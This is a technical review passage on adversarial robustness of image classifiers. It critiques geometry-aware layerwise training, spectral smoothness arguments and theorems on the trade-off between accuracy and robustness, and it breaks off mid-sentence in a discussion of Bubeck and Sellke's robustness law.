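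Layerwise training gives one reason to stop short of collapsing each class to a point. If the first layer did this, later layers could not correct its errors, because an image mapped to the wrong point would be indistinguishable from members of that class. Extreme separation can also require a steep feature map, as in the tanh example. A moderate separation target reduces the incentive to steepen the map, although the cross-entropy term still rewards larger gaps between logits.

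An earlier method from the same group provides some evidence. In *Fermi-Bose Machine achieves both generalization and adversarial robustness*, Xie, Wang and Huang (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST digits. Their loss pulled images of the same class together and pushed images of different classes apart only until their squared distance reached a chosen target. As they raised the target, test accuracy rose to a peak, dipped, rose to a higher peak and then fell below that of an ordinary network.

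Robustness to FGSM rose sharply over a narrow range of target distances and then levelled off, while robustness to random noise peaked and then fell. A moderate target was therefore best for accuracy and for robustness to noise, but exceeding it did not clearly reduce robustness to FGSM. One advantage of the newer method's ratio is that, unlike a fixed distance, it does not depend on the scale of the features.

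### What the statistical mechanics predicts

Ren and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer using methods from statistical physics. Instead of following one network through training, they consider every possible weight matrix W and give each a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{c}{2}\|W\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{T}\,\text{loss}(W)\Big).$$

Here c is the strength of a penalty on large weights and T is a "temperature". Lowering T concentrates more of the probability on weights with low loss.

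They then integrate over the weights, which leaves a probability distribution over what the hidden units compute. If zᵢ lists the input to hidden unit i (before the tanh) for every training image, the weight penalty becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, z_i^\top K^{-1} z_i, \qquad K_{\mu\nu} = \frac{x_\mu \cdot x_\nu}{cN},$$

where x_μ is training image μ and N is the number of pixels. This term is large when a unit responds very differently to similar images. It is the part of the theory that directly discourages the layer from stretching small differences, and it comes from the weight penalty, not the distance ratio. The local loss printed for the main experiments has no weight penalty.

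The theory predicts that test error falls as the training set grows and as between-class pairs make up a larger share of all pairs. It also predicts that the distance ratio settles slightly above its target of 1.1. Experiments on MNIST 0s and 1s with 100 hidden units agreed with all three predictions.

The agreement between the theoretical and experimental curves is weaker evidence than it seems, because both describe the same model. The theoretical curves come from simulating the hidden units and the experimental ones from simulating the weights, so a match mainly confirms that the integration was done correctly. The theory also replaces the ratio with (d_F − αd_B)², which a network can reduce to zero by shrinking all its features to a point.

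None of the three predictions concerns robust accuracy. For robustness, Ren and colleagues show two-dimensional maps of the features under FGSM. The two digits still form separate clusters, but the boundary between them becomes crowded. Xie and colleagues derived a formula for accuracy under an ℓ2 attack, but only for a single unit and two normally distributed classes.

### The experiments

The main experiments use fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units, trained on MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. Ren and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs and plotted them as curves, without listing the accuracies.

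Geometry-aware learning reached about the same clean accuracy as ordinary training, and deeper layers classified more accurately than earlier ones. Under both FGSM and Gaussian noise, accuracy fell as the perturbations grew, but more slowly in the deeper layers. The ordinary network was less robust than the geometry-aware one.

They compare the robustness of different settings using the area under the curve of accuracy against ε. This can hide what happens at small budgets, because a network can gain area by staying accurate under large perturbations. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 corresponds to an ε of 0.063 on their scale, and the common MNIST budget of 0.3 corresponds to 0.6. Accuracy at these two values would be easier to compare with other work than the area.

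The abstract claims robustness to "white or black box attacks". The black-box attack is probably Gaussian noise. *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Jiang, Zhou and Huang, 2020), from the same group, uses the term that way because adding noise requires no knowledge of the model. But adding noise is not an attack in the usual sense, since it involves neither querying the network nor transferring adversarial examples from another one. Robustness to noise is also very weak evidence of adversarial robustness because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, as in the linear account.

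Tanh units with large inputs can mask the gradient that FGSM needs. The gradient from a deeper layer passes through more of these units before reaching the pixels, so masking could also make deeper layers look more robust. The main text reports no iterated attack that could rule this out.

It is also unclear how much the distance ratio contributes. Jiang and colleagues had already trained eight-layer networks on MNIST with frozen random read-outs and no distance term, and the deeper layers were also more robust to noise and FGSM than the early ones. They perturbed each layer's input rather than the image, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, training layer by layer may produce much of the pattern without controlling the geometry.

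An ordinary network that stopped training early would also be a weak baseline. Haldar et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, found that longer training, or an optimiser that uses second derivatives, significantly improved robustness without adversarial training. Ren and colleagues refer readers to their supplement for adversarial training, and object that it needs an extra optimisation and lowers clean accuracy.

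### Smoothness and the spectrum of the features

Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness to smoothness, meaning that similar images produce similar features. They judge smoothness from the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix (the variances along the principal directions), sorted from largest to smallest. If the nth eigenvalue is proportional to n^(−γ), the eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent γ. With γ = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with γ = 2 it has a hundredth.

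The idea comes from neuroscience. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mice looking at natural images and found an exponent close to 1. They also proved a limit on how slowly the spectrum of a smooth code can decay. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) summarises this limit as a requirement that the exponent exceed 1 + 2/d if the images vary along d dimensions and the number of neurons is infinite.

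A rough argument shows where this limit comes from. Think of the neurons' responses as a sum of waves over the space of images. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequencies up to k grows as k^d, so the nth wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d). A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency, so the average squared slope of the whole response is proportional to

$$\sum_n n^{2/d}\, n^{-\gamma},$$

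which is finite only if γ > 1 + 2/d. The limit is 3 for d = 1 but only 1.02 for d = 100. Natural images vary in many ways, so the mouse cortex seemed to be right at the limit, using as many dimensions as it could while staying smooth.

Pospisil and Pillow (2024) reanalyzed the same recordings in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* and showed that the original estimation method was biased. They found a broken power law, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten directions and about 1.2 for the rest. The second exponent still allows a smooth code if d is greater than 10, but the new estimates no longer place the cortex at the limit. Pospisil and Pillow conclude that this weakens the theory's power to explain the data. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques,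 but from only 166 neurons and with the older method.

Ren and colleagues found a broken power law in all three hidden layers of their networks, and present this as a similarity with the mouse cortex. Networks trained in the ordinary way also had two exponents, but the second part of their spectrum decayed more slowly. Ren and colleagues attribute these networks' weak robustness to this slower decay.

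This explanation has several problems. The limit assumes infinitely many neurons, but any tanh network with finite weights is smooth, so the exponent can at most indicate how steep the network tends to be. The covariance describes how features differ between clean images, not how they change under attack. Alqithami's narrow spikes, for example, bring the boundary up to the data without changing the covariance. Fast decay is also not enough for robustness. In a fully collapsed ten-class network, the features of the training images vary in only nine directions, so the spectrum drops to zero after the ninth eigenvalue. This is the fastest decay a tail can have, yet PGD fools such networks on nearly every image.

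The resemblance to the mouse cortex may also be a coincidence. Jiang and colleagues saw a sharp drop in the spectrum around the tenth direction in networks trained on ten digits. Ten class means span nine directions, so the number of classes could explain that drop, but it cannot explain the break in the cortex's spectrum.

### What happens when researchers change the spectrum

Nassar and colleagues tested the idea more directly by adding a penalty that pushed the spectrum towards 1/n beyond the tenth direction. They used MNIST and attacked the networks with FGSM and 40-step PGD. In a network with one hidden layer, the penalty flattened the spectrum, spreading the features over many more dimensions than in an ordinary network, and increased robustness. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Ren and colleagues' explanation.

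They also tested a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, the same sizes as in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Imposing the 1/n spectrum on the last hidden layer alone did not make the network more robust, but imposing it on all three did. Penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which limits the network's sensitivity directly, improved robustness even more, although the resulting spectra did not follow 1/n.

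Even the link between smoothness and reliable coding is in doubt, because Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) prove in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* that a population of neurons can encode a stimulus accurately without smooth responses. Their result concerns how much information the responses carry about the stimulus, not deliberate attacks, and a code can preserve that information and still leave a particular classifier easy to fool.

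### A test that could settle the claim

The networks are small enough that a proper test would take little compute. It would start with AutoAttack and a many-step PGD attack with restarts on the logit margin. Both would use the usual perturbation budgets and smaller ones, such as 1/255 and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where a modest gain would be easier to see. Counting how many input gradients are exactly zero would show whether saturated tanh units were blocking the attack.

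The most important control is the same layerwise training without the distance term. If the resulting network were equally robust, its robustness would come from the local training or the frozen read-outs. Training a second network end to end with the distance term would test whether the term helps without layerwise training. The ordinary baseline should be trained until it stops improving, and the comparison should include networks trained with a gradient penalty and with adversarial training.

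Researchers could then vary α while keeping clean accuracy about the same, and measure how far the strongest attack moves the features in each layer. If the geometric account is right, a well-chosen target should reduce this movement relative to the feature margin. If only the distances between clean features change, the method has the same shortcoming as the earlier clustering losses.

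## Proofs that robustness can cost accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's clean accuracy. A better training method might avoid that loss, unless the task itself makes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable. Several theorems prove that the trade-off is unavoidable for some artificial tasks. How far these results apply to images depends on their assumptions about the data, the perturbation budget and the classifier.

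### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed the best-known example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

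The strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by η, towards the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

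An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign matches the label only 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't turn the strong feature from 1 into −1. The attacker needs to know the label but not the classifier's weights, so the same perturbation works on every classifier that relies on the weak features.

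### The theorem and its proof

Combining the strong and weak features more cleverly does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error is at most δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

This holds for any classifier, including a deep network trained on unlimited data.

The proof compares attacked inputs of one class with clean inputs of the other. When an input with label +1 has a correct strong feature, the attack leaves that feature pointing to +1 but makes the weak features distributed like those of the −1 class. The attacked input is then distributed like a clean input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell these two kinds of input apart, so classifying more of one kind correctly means misclassifying more of the other.

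Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its clean error is

$$pA + (1-p)B \le \delta.$$

Under attack, the classifier is right about a share B of the first group and a share A of the second, so its robust accuracy is at most pB + (1 − p)A. Multiplying the inequality by p/(1 − p) gives

$$pB + \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,A \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

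Since p is at least ½, the ratio p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left side is therefore at least pB + (1 − p)A, which proves the bound.

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.95 × 0.01/0.05, or 19%. Out of 1,000 inputs, 50 have a wrong strong feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes ten errors, so it misclassifies at most a fifth of those 50. The attack makes the other 950 inputs look like those 50, but with the opposite labels, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of the 950 right, or 190.

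A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one with 95% clean accuracy can have up to 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both, for any budget below 1. Complete robustness to the attack on the weak features therefore lowers clean accuracy by at most five points here. In general, the loss is at most 1 − p, which is zero if the strong feature is always right.

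The trade-off also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would keep a mean of 0.02, two standard deviations from zero. It would be right 97.7% of the time under attack, so it would beat the strong feature in both standard accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### How training chooses between the features

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that the training method determines which features a linear classifier relies on. When p is at most 0.975 and η is at least 4/√d, ordinary training gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training with a budget of at least 2η sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, which gives an accuracy of p on both clean and attacked inputs.

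They found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that separates MNIST 5s from 7s, with ε = 0.2. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 13.7% to 76.1%. (The clean test accuracy they report for the robust classifier, 70.05%, must be a misprint, since it is lower than the same classifier's test accuracy under attack.) The robust classifier gave no weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. The sum of its absolute weights was 13.7, compared with 41.1 for the ordinary classifier, so the same attack could shift its output only a third as far.

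Ordinary training on only the pixels most correlated with the label made the classifier more robust than adversarial training did. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts.

The evidence from deep networks is less direct. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. On MNIST, with a small ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it raised clean accuracy slightly, from 99.31% to 99.41%. Adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, particularly on MNIST, and lower it when there were many. This fits the theorem, which does not depend on a shortage of data, but it doesn't show that the networks had stopped using features like the weak ones in the theorem's model.

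### TRADES: two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a training method, TRADES. They start by splitting a classifier's robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can change its prediction.

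Their example of a conflict has a single input feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label switches every ε, dividing the line into strips of alternating classes. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has a natural error of 50% but no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%, half that of the accurate classifier.

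This conflict depends on how narrow the strips are. If each strip were 10ε wide, the accurate classifier would have a robust error of about 20%, because only inputs within ε of an edge would be vulnerable. No other classifier could do better, since two inputs from different classes that are less than 2ε apart can't both be safe. Robust accuracy would still be lower than clean accuracy, but giving up clean accuracy wouldn't improve it.

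Training can't minimise the two errors directly, because counts of mistakes have no useful gradient. TRADES replaces them with smooth losses. In the form given by *SORA* (2026), the loss for one image is

$$\text{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities and CE is the cross-entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities change under attack and is zero if they stay the same. (Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ.) The second term doesn't use the true label, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

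Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack. The cross-entropy is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so the total loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6. A network that ignores the image and always gives each class a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 for any β. The first network therefore has the lower loss with β = 1 but the higher loss with β = 6.

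Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off in an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and improved accuracy under attack by only 6. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, varying β across its whole range changed clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point.

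With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Its natural error was therefore 2.4 points higher and its boundary error 12 points lower. TRADES also won a 2018 competition for defences against black-box attacks, and it remained more robust than ordinary adversarial training when later tested with AutoAttack.

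In the theory behind TRADES, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for two classes, the smooth losses limit how far a classifier's robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. The bound holds for any data distribution, and in the worst case no bound of this kind could be tighter. In a test on MNIST 1s and 3s, the bound was about 1.2% and the measured robust error was about 0.6%. This upper limit is a reason to minimise the losses, but it does not prove that these costs are necessary, and the evidence that accuracy and robustness conflict comes only from the strips.

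### A limit on how far the boundary moves

A theorem from October 2026 limits the cost from above. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two classifiers. The Bayes classifier assigns each input to the class that is more likely there, which gives the lowest possible clean error. The adversarial classifier has the lowest possible robust error at budget ε. Within any bounded region, they prove that the distance between the two classifiers' decision regions is at most

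$$C\sqrt{\epsilon} \;\text{ if the Bayes boundary may have corners,} \qquad C\epsilon \;\text{ if it is smooth.}$$

The constant C can differ between the two cases and depends on the data, the norm, the region and the number of dimensions.

Every input within ε of the decision boundary is vulnerable, so adversarial training moves the boundary to make it shorter. Cutting off a sharp corner at a distance r from its tip shortens the boundary in proportion to r, which reduces the robust error in proportion to εr. It also misclassifies inputs near the tip, which adds error in proportion to r³. The best compromise is an r proportional to √ε. A smooth boundary moves less because it has no corners to cut.

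The loss of clean accuracy can be smaller than this movement suggests. Inputs near the Bayes boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class, so assigning a thin band of them to the less likely class adds little error. If the band has width w, the added error is at most of order w².

Morris and colleagues assume two classes and a classifier that can take any shape. The probability densities of the classes must be continuous, and every point in the space must be possible for at least one class. Near the boundary, the densities may change only at a limited rate, and the gap between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. These conditions exclude the earlier examples. The strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' model takes only two values and so has no continuous density, and in the striped example the more likely class changes abruptly at each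 edge.

The conditions also fit natural images badly, because most points in pixel space are noise that belongs to neither class. The constant could be so large that the bound is uninformative at realistic perturbation sizes. A version for finite training sets needs at least about ε^(−3d/2) examples in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 images, ignoring constants.

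Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier ones about simple classifiers. In one, Nakkiran proved that, on a particular task, any linear classifier with a low clean error has a robust error close to 100%. He argued that robustness conflicted with simplicity, and that a more complex classifier could avoid the conflict. Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' theorem as another result about linear classifiers, but its proof covers all classifiers, so a larger network could not avoid the conflict it establishes.

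### Linear transformers on Gaussian mixtures

Another theorem from October 2026 gives the exact conditions under which robustness does not reduce accuracy. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studies transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. Such a model receives labelled examples of a new task and an unlabelled input, and predicts the input's label without changing its weights. During adversarial training, an attacker perturbs the unlabelled input by a limited ℓ2 distance.

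Every task has two classes, each normally distributed, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Tasks differ only by a random rotation. Let r be the number of distinct variances among the directions in which the class means differ. Kumano proves that, even with unlimited tasks and examples, the trained model has a higher clean error than the best classifier whenever the perturbation budget is above zero and r is at least 2. If r is 1, the two errors are equal.

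The reason is visible in the weights of the best classifiers:

$$\text{ordinary: } \Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{robust: } (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where τ grows with the budget. The robust classifier behaves as if every direction had extra variance τ, much as in Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model. If all the relevant variances are equal, this only rescales the weights and leaves the predictions unchanged. If they differ, it changes the balance between directions and turns the boundary.

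In the earlier two-direction example, the variances differ, so r is 2. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.133, τ is 0.1. Moving from the ordinary to the robust classifier lowers clean accuracy from 98.7% to 86.6% and raises robust accuracy from 44% to 82%.

The loss in accuracy can also be negligible. If μ is (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 0.9, r is still 2, but robustness under a similar budget lowers accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The theorem guarantees only that the loss is above zero.

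The proof assumes that the class means differ, that the data vary in every direction, and that the budget is smaller than the length of μ. The transformer must have at least r layers, and training must find the weights that minimize the adversarial loss. The loss function must be smooth and strictly convex, like the logistic loss.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, but this drop is within the variation between runs. These results are consistent with a trade-off, but they don't test the theorem, because neither the images nor the networks meet its assumptions.

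### What a conflict requires

In each of these conflicts, some inputs lie within ε of a point where the most accurate classifier would give a different label. In the striped example, the attacker moves an input into a strip with a different correct label, but robust error is still measured against the old label. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, judging by the clean data, an attacked input is more likely to come from the other class than from its original one. It counts as an adversarial example in the usual sense only if people rely on the strong feature and ignore the weak ones.

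If no inputs were this close to such a point, the most accurate classifier would already be as robust as possible. Its robust error would equal its natural error, and no other classifier could have a lower robust error.

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge the common assumption that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, such as a person, exists for standard image datasets. They reply that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may depend on such features, in which case robust training would lower their accuracy because of a limitation in the networks or their training rather than in the task.

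A shortage of training data could cause the same loss of accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) studies this possibility by adding unlabelled images to training, with labels supplied by an ordinary network. If more data removes the loss, it is not inherent to the task.

The trade-off also depends on how robustness is defined. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers a weaker standard, under which a classifier may fail on a small share of the allowed perturbations. For some classes of problem, a classifier can meet this standard with almost no loss of clean accuracy. In the example with 10,000 weak features, changing each one by 0.06 in a random direction typically moves their average by only 0.0006, so almost every allowed perturbation is harmless. The conflict with accuracy arises because the worst-case standard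 also requires the classifier to withstand the rare perturbation that shifts all the features in the same direction.

Recent summaries correctly limit the theorem to some data distributions. Zhao writes that "there are distributions where" robustness lowers accuracy, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) says that the two can conflict "under certain data distributions". None of these proofs shows that natural images have such a distribution. One way to check is to measure whether images of different classes ever come within 2ε of each other.

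## Evidence that real image classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets and found that every distance exceeded 2ε. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from the images. But they showed only that an accurate and robust classifier exists, and training may still fail to find it.

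### Distances between differently labelled images

For each training and test image, Yang and colleagues searched for the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. SVHN is a set of photographed house-number digits.

| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
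| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figures leave out three of the 73,257 training images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases. The MNIST classes would be far enough apart even at the larger perturbation budget of 0.3.

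These distances are weaker evidence than they seem. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ if any one of their 3,072 values differs by at least 54 brightness steps. Almost any two photographs differ that much somewhere, whatever they show. If the labels were assigned at random, the classes would probably still be this far apart, except where a dataset contains near-duplicates.

The smallest distance between classes also tends to shrink as a dataset grows, because there are more pairs of images to compare. Yang and colleagues accept that classes might come close together with unlimited images, but argue that the images responsible would be too rare to appear in the test sets. They also cite studies that calculated that the lowest robust error any classifier could have on standard datasets is zero at typical perturbation sizes.

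### A classifier built from distances

Let Xᵢ be the set of all possible images of class i, and suppose that any two of these sets are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues give each class the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\operatorname{dist}(x, X_i)$$

and choose the class with the lowest score. An image of class y has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving the image by less than r changes each distance by less than r, and so each score by less than 1. The score for class y therefore stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the label can't change. This classifier is right on every image, with or without an attack, at any budget below r. If the smallest training distance in CIFAR-10 held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual budget.

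However, nobody has the full sets Xᵢ. Applied to the training images alone, the same method becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier, and the measured distances don't show that the training image closest to a new image belongs to the right class. A CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 away from every training image of a wrong class, but it may be just as far from those of its own class.

Yang and colleagues also built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets. They left open how to train such networks with existing methods.

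### Robust on training images, fragile on new ones

To see where existing methods fall short, they trained networks in several ways and compared two properties. One was local smoothness. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the change that moved the network's output most relative to its own size, then averaged these ratios (a lower figure means a smoother network). The other was the generalisation gap, the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy. The attack was ten-step PGD, and a second attack led to similar conclusions. For CIFAR-10 they found:

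| Training method | Clean test accuracy | Clean gap | Test accuracy under attack | Gap under attack | Local Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 6.2 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 14.2 | 21.3% | 3.9 | 29 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 16.3 | 43.5% | 49.9 | 26 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 14.5 | 48.6% | 42.7 | 13 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 84.7% | 11.9 | 52.3% | 26.5 | 8 |

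The most robust networks were also among the smoothest, but smoothness did not determine robustness. A network trained with the gradient penalty was about as smooth as an adversarially trained one but half as accurate under attack. The smoothness estimate also depends on the scale of the network's outputs.

The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images but on only 43.5% of test images. It was therefore large enough to be robust on nearly all the images it had seen, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

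Dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, is a standard way to improve generalisation. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES (with β = 3) raised its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES but slightly lowered accuracy under attack for ordinary adversarial training.

### Too few training images

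A shortage of data could produce gaps like these. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, even when a single classifier could be both. In their model, the two classes follow normal distributions with means θ and −θ and the same spread in every direction.

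Suppose inputs have 3,072 coordinates, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. A learner who has seen one example can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. That classifier is right on more than 99.9% of new inputs. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, its accuracy under attack is only about 2%, because the weights include the example's noise and the attacker can exploit all of it. Averaging ten examples cancels enough of the noise to raise accuracy under attack above 99%.

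When the noise is about as large as it can be for one example to suffice for standard accuracy, robustness in d dimensions takes on the order of ε²√d examples. With fewer than roughly ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm can achieve much better than 50% accuracy under attack. With enough examples, this task has no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, unlike the constructed tasks in which the two unavoidably conflict.

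Schmidt and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in real images. As they added SVHN training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, based on networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whose robustness is easy to certify. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which extra training data makes an adversarially trained model less accurate on clean inputs.

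### What unlabelled images can recover

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows how adding correctly labelled examples can lower clean accuracy when data are scarce. Suppose the true output is a weighted sum of three inputs with weights (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1). If the learner picks the smallest weights that fit, it gets (0, 0, 1). Adding the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0) changes these weights to (0.5, 0.5, 1), which improves the first weight but makes the second wrong. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.75. Adversarial training adds perturbed examples and could do similar harm.

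The proposed remedy, robust self-training, adversarially trains a network on the original data and the extra images labelled by an ordinary network. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the paper proves that robust self-training never increases the clean error and that its robust error equals its clean error.

On CIFAR-10, the unlabelled data were 500,000 extra pictures. The attack was a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255:

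| Training method | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with unlabelled images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both the clean and robust accuracy of the robust networks. They also helped ordinary training, so robust networks trained with the extra images should be compared with ordinary networks that had them too. With the extra images, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6, and the gap between ordinary training and TRADES shrank from 11.2 to 6.7. A lack of data therefore explains a good part of the gap on CIFAR-10, but this experiment doesn't show that it explains all of it.

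### Classifiers that are too simple or too small

Another possibility is that an accurate and robust classifier has to be more complex than the ones people train. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks where this is true. In one task, every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 100,000 coordinates, their sum is typically 2,000 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 316, so a linear classifier that adds them up is almost never wrong. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can shift that sum by 50,000. Every linear classifier is vulnerable to this attack, but rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding removes the attacker's changes.

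Rounding is a simple fix, so Nakkiran added a harder task. One coordinate reveals the label but is so small that an attacker can overwrite it. The other coordinates also determine the label, but only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. A robust classifier therefore exists, but it would take too long to run on large inputs.

Both tasks are artificial, and they show only that simplicity can be the obstacle. Yang and colleagues' MNIST results are consistent with this. In their smaller network, TRADES with β = 6 lowered clean accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%. In their larger network, clean accuracy was 99.5% with ordinary training and 99.6% with TRADES, and accuracy under attack with TRADES was 98.7%.

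Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, made a more general argument about size. Fitting n training examples takes roughly n parameters, but they proved that fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the dimension of the inputs. For a network with p parameters that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, the Lipschitz constant L is at least of the order of

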